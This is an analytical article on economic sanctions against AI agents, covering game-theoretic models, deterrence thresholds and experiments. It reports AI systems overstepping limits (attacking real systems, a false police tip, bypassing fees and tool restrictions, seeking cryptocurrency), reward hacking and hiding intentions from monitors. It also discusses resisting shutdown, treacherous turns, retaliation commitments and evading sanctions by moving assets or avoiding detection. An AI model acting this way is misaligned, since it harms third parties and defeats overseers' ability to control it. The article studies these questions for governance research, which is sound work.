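# Withholding compute, energy and money as economic sanctions against AI systems

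## What it means to sanction an AI system

Economic sanctions are penalties on trade or finance that a state or an institution uses to change what another state, group or person does. Common forms are embargoes, asset freezes and limits on bank transactions. Sanctioning an AI system would mean withholding compute, energy or money to change what the system does. An AI system runs on computer chips, which need electricity, and much of what it might do on the internet costs money. People own the chips, the power stations and the payment companies, so they could threaten to cut off an AI system that misbehaves, or cut it off without a threat. Researchers in AI, law and sanctions between states can all study how much influence this gives people over AI systems, and for how long. Those who study sanctions between states have a much longer record to work from.

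From here on, a *sanction* means withholding or taking away a resource because of what the target has done or might do. The *sender* is the party that imposes the sanction, and the *target* is the party it is aimed at. A cloud company that closes a data centre for repairs stops every AI system running there, and a customer whose budget runs out stops one, but neither is imposing a sanction, because neither is responding to what an AI system did or might do.

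### Agents, models and instances

The target is usually an *AI agent*, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as using software or making payments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent does this "with little to no human oversight". A plain chatbot answers a message and then waits for the next one. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares older systems, which produce content on request, to a copilot, and agents to an autopilot. OpenAI's first agent, Operator, came out in January 2025 and could order groceries or book flights by clicking and typing in a web browser.

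An agent is built on an AI model, a large file of numbers that a developer sets by training on data. Ordinary software gives the model a goal and a record of what has happened so far. The model produces the next action, such as opening a page or sending a payment. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. A long task can repeat this loop thousands of times, and each repetition uses chips.

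An *instance* is one running copy of a model. Many can run at once from the same stored file, each with its own task and its own record. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone who asks an agent to speed up their home internet. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, and these consult models from several other companies. It is hard to say how many AI agents this example involves. Seventeen copies is a plausible number, since the maker of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, advertises that it can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. A sender that cuts off an instance ends that run but does not erase the model, and anyone who has the file and some chips can start another.

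A *misaligned* AI system pursues goals that the people responsible for it do not want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper on arguments for AI catastrophe, finds that definitions of the word cover both goals and behaviour that people did not intend or do not want, but for simplicity it discusses only goals. In one of its examples, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to pursue the keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. If that counts as misalignment, some misalignment in artificial agents is unsurprising, and the paper concludes that an argument for AI systems disempowering humanity requires a much stronger sense of the word.

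AI companies also use the word "misaligned" for conduct. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed several incidents in 2026 in which a single instance of Claude had attacked real computer systems during a cybersecurity test. It called the actions misaligned, although the models had been trying to solve the test exercises throughout. So a sender may be dealing with a bad goal or with a bad way of pursuing a harmless one, and the two can look alike from outside.

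### What a running agent uses up

*Compute* is the processing capacity of computer chips. Arbel and colleagues write, "An AI with no compute cannot even run." Agents seldom run on their own chips. The person or company that operates an agent can pay a model's developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, for each piece of text the model reads and writes, and the developer provides the chips. Or the operator can rent chips by the hour from a cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft, and run a model on them, usually an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

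The choice affects who could impose sanctions. The developer of a closed model can refuse service. Once an operator has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can no longer withhold it, and the power to stop it lies with whoever controls the chips. Further up the supply chain, a few firms design and manufacture those chips, chiefly Nvidia and the Taiwanese company TSMC. But the chips running a model at any moment may be hard to identify. Arbel and colleagues note that a single conversation with a language model can move between many chips in different parts of the world.

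Most agents never pay for electricity directly. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI in data centres, draws up to 700 watts, and cooling adds to that. The data centre's operator buys the power from a utility or a generating company, or produces some on site, and recovers the cost through the rent it charges, so an agent's own accounts would normally show a compute bill but no electricity bill.

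Money pays for compute and nearly everything else an agent uses, including data, software subscriptions, advertising, goods, and the labour of people or other agents. Banks, card networks and payment companies hold and move this money, usually through an account in the name of the person or company behind the agent. Some of these firms have begun to build products for agents as customers. Kolt cites the payment company Stripe, which in November 2024 published a way to add payments to an agent's work. An agent with the right digital key can also send cryptocurrency without going through a bank.

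### States, companies and AI systems as targets

Many measures that restrict AI target people. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to slow AI development there, particularly for military use. These limits are a sanction on a state over its AI programme, and are not meant to give Chinese AI models an incentive to behave differently.

A government can also penalise a company for what its AI did, most obviously with a fine. Regulators already impose large fines for ordinary corporate misconduct. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices. If pricing software had done the coordinating, a fine on its owners would still work through people, without the software needing to register the penalty. Managers and shareholders would lose money, and they would then retrain, restrict or withdraw the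 software.

Pressure on a company is easy to confuse with sanctions against its AI system, because it can take away the system's resources as a side effect. In 2026 the US administration threatened Anthropic with export controls. The White House said the company had given a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos, one of its most advanced models. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the access without needing the threat. Axios reported in *They screwed us* (2026) that the wider dispute sent Anthropic's models offline. But the administration was trying to influence Anthropic's managers rather than bargain with Mythos.

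Of these measures, only withholding resources from the AI system itself counts as a sanction against an AI system in the sense used from here on. The sender stops the agent's compute, freezes the account it spends from or bars it from a market. This affects what the agent decides to do or what it is able to do. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes measures of this kind alongside the fines and bans that regulators impose on firms. A platform that catches agents colluding could take away their communication channels or their access to certain tools, or exclude them from transactions temporarily or permanently. The paper also counts score penalties as sanctions, which lower a learning agent's reward whenever it colludes. Score penalties fall outside the definition used here because they work by changing the agent and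 take no resource from it.

Legal scholars disagree about whether to sanction an AI system itself or only the people responsible for it. Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote as representing an influential school, holds that the law does not treat AI agents as bearers of rights or responsibilities, so the only legal question is what people owe one another when an AI system does good or harm. Arbel and colleagues agree that it must be possible to identify the responsible human, but they think this will not be enough, because agents already make countless decisions that no person reviews, and a competent agent that can advance its goal by doing harm will sometimes do so without telling anyone. They argue that such an agent will refrain if the legal penalty would set its goal back more than the harm would advance it.

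Their argument requires the agent's behaviour to depend on what it expects to happen to its resources, which experiments can check. It does not require the agent to be conscious. It also allows a regulator to sanction both owner and agent, for example by fining the owner and freezing the agent's account on the same day.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

What it means to sanction an AI system has become a practical question because agents now act on real websites, sometimes in ways nobody asked for. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was following Anthropic's instructions to generate example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the tip form and indicated that it might have information about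 a case. It left no name or contact details. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The tip went to the site's spam and never reached an investigator. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the wider pattern. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted sensitive forms that it should have left alone. It worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than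 the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

The Philadelphia case is weak evidence of dangerous goals. The model was told to invent tasks and perform them, and it did so on a page where a sensible person would have stopped. Anthropic's explanation for most of the behaviour is more relevant to sanctions. The company attributes it to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as quoted by ABC News. A sanction is also a restriction. In the cases where data was behind a fee or a token, an agent lacked something it needed and found a way to do without it, but showed no sign of resisting anybody.

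The responses had different targets. White House officials said that AI firms must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models, Stan reported, which places a duty on companies. Anthropic said it was modifying its training, which changes the model. It also turned off live internet access for its internal tests. Cutting off access comes closest to a sanction on the AI system, because the company withheld something its agents had been using in response to what they had done with it. But the company did this as a general precaution and offered no agent anything in return for behaving better.

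### A trading agent as a worked example

Kolt discusses a test that the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed in 2023, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The example below uses a more modest business, which is easier to reason about, and its figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose an agent runs a small trading business, buying goods online and reselling them. It makes $14,000 a month after paying for stock. It pays a cloud company $10,000 a month for compute, including electricity, which leaves $4,000. It also holds a $50,000 reserve with a payment company. A person set the agent up and the accounts are in that person's name, but the agent makes the daily decisions, with the aim of keeping the business running and growing.

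Suppose the agent begins to post false reviews of its rivals' products. A court could fine the owner, but that would penalize a person. The cloud company could sanction the agent by threatening to end the rental, and the payment company could do so by freezing the reserve. The effect depends heavily on which resource the sender withholds. If a sender blocked only the agent's income, the reserve would still buy five months of compute. If the cloud company withdrew the compute, the agent would stop at once with its $50,000 unspent, unless it had already arranged to run somewhere else.

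## Why control of resources could influence an AI's choices

The cloud company can stop the trading agent by ending the rental. Whether the threat of ending it would change what the agent does is a harder question. The argument that it would has five premises:

1. An agent with goals needs resources to achieve them.
2. People control those resources.
3. The agent can foresee losing them if it misbehaves.
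4. The loss it expects is larger than its gain from misbehaving.
5. People would carry out the threat.

If all five premises hold, an agent that picks whatever best serves its goals will behave well, even if its goals are bad. Each premise is plausible for many agents but fails for some.

### Why most goals require resources

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm, because some ways of behaving help with nearly any goal. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), based on that paper, uses the example of a robot that values only playing chess. Even if nobody programs it to do so, the robot has reasons to prevent people from switching it off, which would end its games, and to gather more space, time, energy and matter, which would help it play.

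*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help them achieve the final ones. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Some philosophers doubt that it holds for goals picked at random. The argument about sanctions can hold even if they are right, because it depends on the thesis only for the kinds of goals people actually give to agents, such as running a shop, and pursuing these plainly uses up compute and money.

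Arbel and colleagues' *resource constraint thesis* is that an agent cannot achieve its goals without resources, so whoever controls the resources has influence over what the agent chooses. Omohundro and Bostrom both saw danger in an agent's need for resources, but Arbel and colleagues treat it as an opportunity. They define resources broadly to include licences, permission to use a trademark and access to investments that the law reserves for certain buyers. Compute matters most. An agent without it fails at whatever it was doing. There is a limit to how much more a person can think by eating more, but an agent with more compute can run more copies of itself and reason for longer.

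The thesis requires only that an agent can recognise that it will fail without resources, because it will then favour actions that put those resources at less risk. The agent need not "care" about its existence, "want" its goals or "fear" a sanction, and Arbel and colleagues use such words only to describe behaviour. They point out that even *E. coli* change course as the nutrients and toxins around them change, and that AI agents already adapt to costs, for instance by moving a job from slow hardware to the cloud.

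This is a good reply to the claim that penalties work only on creatures with feelings, but it is incomplete. A bacterium reacts to chemicals that are already there, whereas a threatened sanction lies in the future and will happen only if the agent does a particular thing. In people, fear often connects an act to a later loss. An agent without fear has to make that connection by reasoning, so the argument depends heavily on the third premise.

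In at least one case, an AI agent has sought money as a means to a goal that had nothing to do with money. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes the most serious of the incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude Mythos 5 was trying to solve a test exercise and needed a phone number to register an email address. To buy one, it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a disposable email service and carried on, so the lack of money did not stop it.

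The first premise is weakest for an agent that has nearly finished its task. An agent told to book one flight needs compute for perhaps an hour, which its operator may already have paid for. Losing access next week would not affect the booking. The instance responsible for the false tip in Philadelphia had almost certainly stopped running by the time the police learned of it, too late for a sanction to affect it. To influence such an agent in advance, a sender would have to threaten something that outlasts the task and still matters to the agent's goal. Arbel and colleagues propose company-like legal entities, owned by people and run by AI agents, partly so that a lasting entity holds property it can lose.

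### Control and foresight

The second premise is true today of people as a group, but less so of any single sender. A cloud company controls only its own data centres, and an agent that loses access to them may be able to run on a competitor's.

Even people as a group could lose control. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) considers a highly capable AI system outside human control that can copy itself and secure its own compute or energy. The paper argues that economic sanctions, legal liability and even physical force "may lose effect" on such a system. It says an uncontrollable AI may be unlikely in the near term. The possibility still limits the argument, because threatening to withhold compute won't influence an AI that has a supply people cannot reach.

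An agent might also behave well only until it reaches that point, which AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents with a legal way to acquire assets would tend to hold them where courts can see and confiscate them, and that agents have less reason to go rogue the more they gain from operating legally. This reply works for assets on a public register, but much less well for chips that an agent controls in secret.

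An agent must also foresee a sanction for it to influence the agent's choices. Arbel and colleagues say that a legal penalty can work on an agent only if the agent learns of it while operating. There is little sign of this in the incidents of 2026. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who apply theories from criminology to AI agents, coded 18 incidents that became public between February and September. They write that classical deterrence, in which a would-be offender anticipates punishment, "has no referent in the record". The consequences fell on developers, their testing partners and the victims, and none fell on the agents.

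Most of these agents faced no threat, so the incidents don't show that agents ignore threats. The sample is also skewed, because Lemieux and Abouzeid collected cases in which agents broke a rule and someone disclosed it. An agent that considered breaking a rule but held back because of a likely penalty would not appear.

Mythos 5 is a harder case for the third premise. Its prompt contained a false statement that it had no internet access, and it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. An agent that thinks its surroundings are simulated has no reason to expect a real company to cut off its compute, even if the company has published a policy promising to do so. It is unclear how far Mythos 5 relied on this belief. In follow-up experiments it was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, and Anthropic later concluded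 that its reasoning had been biased towards the simulation story. Belief in a simulation and biased reasoning are both problems for a sender, who needs the agent to take the threat as real and give it due weight.

### Thompson's trade-or-steal game

Needing resources does not by itself encourage an AI system to behave well. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, notes that if others hold resources, an AI system will have reasons to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". An agent therefore compares the lawful route with the others, and the fourth and fifth premises concern the result of that comparison.

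Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models the comparison as a small game. The AI is a superintelligence, far more capable than any person, and gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can trade cash, effort or compute for the zinc, or steal it. If it steals, people can do nothing or impose sanctions, such as fines, caps on electricity and compute, or loss of internet access. At this stage of the paper, the AI is not strong enough to evade the sanctions.

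There are three ways the game can end. Thompson uses only symbols for the payoffs, and the numbers in the last column are illustrative.

| What happens | AI's payoff | People's payoff | AI's payoff in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI trades | E_a | E_h | 4 |
| The AI steals and people do nothing | S_a | −H_h | 10 |
| The AI steals and people sanction it | −P_a | −C_h | −5 |

H_h is the harm people suffer from losing the zinc without payment. C_h is what it costs them to impose the sanction, which includes taking the zinc back. The AI does best if it steals without consequences, second best if it trades and worst if it steals and is then sanctioned, so S_a > E_a > −P_a.

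Thompson solves the game backwards, starting with how people respond once the AI has stolen the zinc. They lose H_h if they do nothing and C_h if they sanction, so they will sanction only if C_h is smaller than H_h. The AI can work this out before it chooses. If C_h is smaller, it expects a sanction, so it trades, because trading gives it 4 and stealing gives it −5. If C_h is larger, it expects people to let the theft go, so it steals, because stealing gives it 10 instead of 4.

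This gives Thompson's credibility condition, which is that people must lose less by sanctioning the AI than they would from the harm they would otherwise bear. The condition does not include the AI's goals or the severity of the sanction. A threat to destroy every chip the AI uses would fail if people would lose more by carrying it out than the zinc was worth to them, and the AI knew that.

When the condition holds, people never have to impose sanctions. The AI trades to avoid them, even though it gives no weight to human welfare. Thompson argues that an agent with any goal has a reason to economise on resources, and a credible sanction makes theft use up more resources than trade. The same reasoning would apply to an AI that wanted chips or political power, or one that used fraud or blackmail. Thompson also applies it to pollution, where the AI damages something people use without taking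 it.

### The chance of getting caught

People in Thompson's game always notice the theft. The calculation below, which is not Thompson's, extends the game to cases where they might not.

Let *p* be the chance that people catch a theft and sanction it. Stealing then pays 10 with probability 1 − *p* and −5 with probability *p*, which comes to 10(1 − *p*) − 5*p*, or 10 − 15*p*. Trading pays 4 for certain. An agent that maximises its expected payoff will steal whenever 10 − 15*p* is greater than 4. To deter it, *p* must be at least

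(10 − 4) / (10 + 5) = 0.4.

The agent steals when the chance of a sanction is 30%, because stealing is then worth 5.5, but trades when the chance is 50% and stealing is worth 2.5. In Thompson's symbols, the agent trades once the chance of a sanction exceeds (S_a − E_a) / (S_a + P_a).

The threshold depends on the agent's temptation and the sender's *leverage*. Temptation is how much more the agent gets from an unpunished theft than from trading, which is 6 here. Leverage is how much worse off the agent would be under the sanction than if it complied, which is 9 here because its payoff falls from 4 to −5. The threshold is temptation divided by the sum of the two, or 6/15.

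Idowu and colleagues describe the core logic of sanctions against collusion as imposing penalties greater than the benefits. In the example, the penalty of 9 exceeds the benefit of 6, but the agent will still steal if its chance of being sanctioned is below 40%.

The trading agent from the earlier example has $50,000 with a payment company. Suppose false reviews would bring it an extra $6,000, and the company would freeze the whole reserve and recover the $6,000 if it found out. The threshold is a detection chance of 6,000/56,000, or about 11%, so even fairly poor monitoring would be enough to deter the agent. If the agent had first moved $44,000 out of the company's reach, leverage would fall to $6,000 and the threshold would rise to 50%. If it had moved the full $50,000, even certain detection would give it no reason to stop.

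A sender with a limited ability to detect theft can compensate by making the sanction harsher. In the first example, raising the penalty from 5 to 20 cuts the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2. Raising the value of trade from 4 to 7 has the same effect, because it both reduces the temptation and increases the leverage. For much the same reason, Arbel and colleagues want agents to have lawful ways to gain resources.

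Harsher sanctions also run into a limit, because a sender cannot take more than the agent has, while there is no limit on what the agent could gain by misbehaving. If a single theft were worth 1,000 to the agent instead of 10, because it would let the agent finish everything it was trying to do, people would need at least a 99% chance of catching the theft to deter it. This is a serious problem for using sanctions against the worst things an AI system might do, though the argument for sanctions is much stronger for offenses like fake reviews.

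The agent also has some influence over *p*. Criminologists call it restrictive deterrence when offenders respond to sanctions by changing how they offend rather than stopping. Lemieux and Abouzeid see a parallel in training experiments where penalties for visible bad intentions led models to hide them. The parallel is loose because those penalties changed the models and took no resources away. But an agent that can halve its chance of getting caught may prefer that to giving up the theft, and a sender who sees fewer thefts cannot easily tell whether the agent has stopped stealing or become better at hiding it.

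### Losses that come anyway

Deterrence depends on how much more an agent expects to lose by misbehaving than by behaving well. An agent that trusts nobody may expect to lose the same amount either way, in which case even a large and likely loss will not deter it.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game between an advanced AI and human authorities. The AI can remain peaceful or try to seize control, and the authorities can trust it or strike first. The game has two stable outcomes, mutual peace and mutual attack, in which neither side would do better by changing only its own choice. Which one they reach depends partly on their expectations, and the AI has more incentive to confront people if it anticipates an imminent attack.

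In the trade-or-steal example, this can quickly undo a threat. Let *q* be the chance that people sanction the agent even though it traded, either by mistake or because they had always planned to shut it down. Trading is then worth 4(1 − *q*) − 5*q*, or 4 − 9*q*, and the detection threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6*q*. If the agent thinks it has an even chance of losing its resources despite behaving, people must catch 70% of thefts to deter it. If it is sure it will lose them, people must catch every theft, and even then stealing leaves it no worse off than trading. A sender who wants to influence an agent therefore has to promise both to punish misbehavior and to hold back otherwise, and the agent has to believe both promises.

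Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, reaches a related result in an economic model without deliberate sanctions. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which can use it for productive work or divert some to an unauthorised task. Each agent values its firm's expected profit, for example because revenue pays for its compute. It also values a "proxy score" from the unauthorised task, such as credit for passing a test without solving the real problem. Diverting more capacity lowers the firm's expected profit, which discourages the agent from doing so.

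Pinter then adds a loss that could hit the whole economy and becomes more likely as total diversion rises. No single agent has a noticeable effect on that risk, so each takes it as given. The loss would reduce profits but not proxy scores. As it becomes more likely, honest work is worth less to each agent and diversion becomes more attractive by comparison, which can leave the economy stuck with high diversion and low profits. The model is stylised, but it isolates two ways a threatened loss can backfire. An agent may be unable to avoid the loss by behaving well, and the loss may not reduce what the agent gains by misbehaving.

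### Whether people would carry out the threat

The credibility condition looks easy to meet when an AI steals something valuable and the sender can take it back. Suppose the stolen zinc is worth 8 to people, and they would lose 3 by retaking it and punishing the AI. They would rather lose 3 than 8, so they impose the sanction.

That result assumes that the sanction undoes the harm, which is not possible for many real harms. In Thompson's benchmark the sanction returns the zinc, but freezing an agent's account cannot retrieve leaked medical records. If the harm of 8 remains whatever people do, they lose 11 by sanctioning and 8 by doing nothing. Considering that incident alone, they should not sanction, and an agent that reasons backwards can predict that they won't. Thompson adds the two losses together in this way in a later model, where the AI is too strong for sanctions to work.

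People regularly punish irreversible harms, often with good reason. Cutting off an agent may prevent its next offence or persuade other agents that the threat is real. A sender can also commit itself beforehand, for example with an automatic rule that suspends an account after a confirmed violation, so that nobody has to decide afterwards whether the sanction is worth imposing. Thompson's one-off game includes neither future benefits that could justify the sanction nor a way to commit to it in advance.

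An AI system might be able to make commitments too. Omohundro's talk describes, with credit to the researcher Carl Shulman, how an agent could add to its goals a desire to retaliate even when this sets back its other aims, and then reveal the change to others. If people believed it, they would expect sanctions to lead to more harm, perhaps more than the sanctions were meant to prevent, and this could deter them from imposing any.

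Thompson also treats "the humans" as a single player who both suffers the harm and pays for the sanction. The trading agent's false reviews hurt rival sellers, but the cloud company would lose the agent's monthly payments by ending the rental. Stopping the reviews could easily be worthwhile for people as a whole. The cloud company, however, suffers almost no harm from the reviews and would lose a paying customer, so its threat to end the rental is not credible unless a court, a regulator or its reputation gives it another reason to act.

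## Whether AI agents respond to sanctions

Thompson's AI trades because it compares what it would gain by stealing with what it would lose. Kolt doubts that real AI agents would count the usual penalties as losses. Employers and courts influence people by paying, fining or imprisoning them, which works because people want money and freedom. Kolt argues that AI agents value neither by default, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence would deter one. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize." Developers could train agents to want money or freedom, but Kolt thinks this might backfire. An agent that wanted its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled somebody else's, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

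Under the resource constraint thesis, an agent can respond to sanctions even if it does not value money for its own sake. It only has to see that its task will fail without money or compute. A trading agent cannot buy stock if its account is frozen. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid whatever would get the account frozen. Kolt acknowledges that some researchers expect agents to resist shutdown even if nobody designs them to, which is consistent with this argument.

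Kolt also objects that many of the harms AI agents cause come from incompetence, and the reply does not address this. For example, a customer service agent may give out wrong information about a company's policies because it has never seen a similar question. It gains nothing from the mistake, and threatening to withhold its compute would not teach it the policy. At best, sanctions can influence harm that an agent can foresee and avoid.

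### Penalties in training and threats at run time

Some of the clearest results on AI systems and penalties come from training, in which a program scores a model's behaviour and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Idowu and colleagues describe a study by Chica and colleagues (2024) of simple learning programs that set prices for competing platforms. Without a penalty, the programs learned to keep prices high together. Chica and colleagues then added a penalty whenever a platform's price rose above the market average, and as they increased the penalty, collusion fell almost to zero. The penalty changed the programs directly, so they did not have to understand a threat.

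A threat does not change the model itself. The model reads about the penalty in its instructions or in the record of earlier events, and the threat works only if the model takes it into account when choosing its next action. A cloud company that wants to influence an agent built on someone else's model has to rely on the model doing so.

Penalties in training can also backfire, as when models learned to hide their bad intentions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes one such experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which a monitor read the model's reasoning and penalized signs of cheating. The model kept cheating under heavy training.

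Threats may also lose their influence when the conversation ends. In one of Vaid's experiments, after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a new instance took over with only the previous agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. A new instance could lose the memory of a sanction just as easily, though Vaid did not test penalties in this experiment.

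### Sanctions in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, imposed sanctions on ten AI agents in a simulated town and recorded how they behaved afterwards. Each agent took a turn every game hour. The agents worked for credits, which they spent on energy. They could also punch, intimidate or rob one another, or set fire to buildings. Punching and intimidation raised an agent's Influence, a score that determined its wages. All ten agents ran on the same Grok model. The researchers chose Grok as a worst case because a Grok town had been the most violent in an earlier simulation by Emergence AI.

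In the main test of sanctions, a victim or witness could report a crime from anywhere in town, and the offender lost Influence as soon as the report was proven. In one version, a report had only a limited chance of being proven, which the researchers took from Australian crime statistics. In the other, a record of every action proved any accurate report. Each version ran five times, for two game days.

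One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 233 of the 272 crimes. Sanctioned agents typically reoffended on their next turn, after a median gap of one game hour. After eight of the sanctions, the agent committed no further crime, but seven of those sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, when little time was left to offend. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

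Anchor was instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", including by physical confrontation. In its reasoning, it treated a report as more conflict, so a sanction gave it more of what it wanted. This is good evidence that a penalty fails when it does not set back the agent's goal, but little evidence about how an agent responds when it needs the resource it stands to lose. The researchers also used a version of Grok that does not reason at length before it acts, which makes it poorly suited to weighing future losses.

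Even an agent that cared only about Influence might have kept intimidating others. Hyland-Wood and colleagues roughly calculate that an offender gained 80 points from an intimidation and lost 210 from a proven report. Intimidation would therefore bring a net loss only if the offender expected a sanction more than 38% of the time. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the chance of a sanction was below that threshold, at about 33% where proof was certain and 16% where it was not.

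The other nine agents behaved more as deterrence theory predicts, committing a total of 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when it was certain. But the agents also read different instructions, which stated that a reported crime "may be proven" in the first case and "is always proven" in the second, so the instructions alone could explain the difference.

An earlier study in the same town suggests that the statement mattered. Agents there had to walk to a police station to report a crime and seldom did, so the version with certain proof produced only 11 proven reports over five runs. Although they rarely saw anyone punished, the agents other than Anchor committed 9 crimes in that version, compared with 18 where proof was uncertain and 39 where nobody enforced the rules. Anchor's crimes rose from 152 without enforcement to about 250 with either kind. The numbers are small and the runs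 varied a great deal, but this is some of the better evidence that a threat can influence a running agent that has not been told to seek conflict.

### When a fine becomes a price

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) varied the size and likelihood of a fine more systematically. They had twelve models each act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

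A company that cared only about money would break the rule unless the expected fine was larger than the saving. With a $2,400 fine, it would obey only if it was certain to be caught. A $4,800 fine would require a 50% chance of being caught, and a $7,200 fine about 33%. The researchers described the chance of an audit in words, as unlikely for the small fine, possible for the medium one and likely for the large one.

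Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, complied less often under a weak penalty than under none. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, it always chose a certified supplier. When they added a small, unlikely fine, it did so only 34% of the time. A large, likely fine brought it back to 100%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price.

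Five of the twelve models, however, always obeyed the command, with or without the small fine. The researchers ran each combination only 25 times, so each percentage is uncertain by about ten points either way, but the drop for Gemini is far too large for that to explain.

News of enforcement also had a large effect. With a softer wording of the rule and the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8% of the time, but 92% of the time when it also read that another company had been fined. Under the same wording and fine, compliance fell to 9% or less in all twelve models when the user mentioned an urgent deadline.

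The experiment shows that some models can read about a penalty, weigh it and change their choice, as the third premise requires. But the company would have paid the fine, so the agent risked none of its own resources and was arguably just doing its job by keeping costs down.

### Punishment in public-goods games

Economists often study punishment with a public-goods game. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping its tokens and still taking a share of the pool. When people play, letting them punish free riders usually raises contributions.

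In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave one AI agent in each group, the manager, the power to punish or reward the rest. This appeared to have a large effect. Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of rounds without a manager and in 100% with one. For Qwen Plus, an Alibaba model, the share rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%.

But the groups with a manager could also talk to each other, and talking alone brought Grok's cooperation to 95% and Qwen's to 62%. Groups of mixed models give a better comparison because they could talk both with and without a manager. When Seyedin and colleagues removed the manager from these groups, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every group that included Qwen, and by half a point in the one that did not. So the manager did restrain Qwen, the worst free rider, though the rewards may explain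 part of the effect.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), AI agents chose each round between a group that allowed punishment and one that did not. GPT-4o joined the punishing group 98% of the time and never free-rode, but hardly punished anyone. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini joined it only 28% of the time and contributed little or nothing in 69% of cases. It may have been avoiding punishment, since an agent that plans to free-ride has reason to go where nobody can punish it, but its choice of group does not prove this. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

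A threat also works only if its target reasons backwards from the sanction, as Thompson's AI does. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found no sign of such reasoning in Qwen 2.5, a family of small, older models. A player that reasons backwards keeps its tokens in the last round, since nobody can respond afterwards, but these models contributed as usual even when told which round was last. Affonso (2026), whose benchmark of 25 models Teo cites, however, found that models stopped cooperating in the last round. This ability evidently varies between models, so a threat that works on one may not work on another.

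In some experiments, AI agents impose the punishment, and they can do it badly. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 public-goods games in which an AI leader could fine the other players, and they could offer it payments. Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna imposed smaller fines on free riders who offered bribes, even when told to put the group's earnings first. A target that can lower its fine with a small bribe has less reason to comply. Leaders running on Claude Haiku 5.5 received few bribes but set fines so badly that they wasted part of what the group had gained by cooperating.

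### Seeing a cheat rejected

If sanctions also deter agents that only see others punished, a sender would not have to punish every offender. In Vaid's main experiments, which bear on this, agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They could report the bad test or submit honest code that failed, but their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass it. When working alone, 7% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated anyway.

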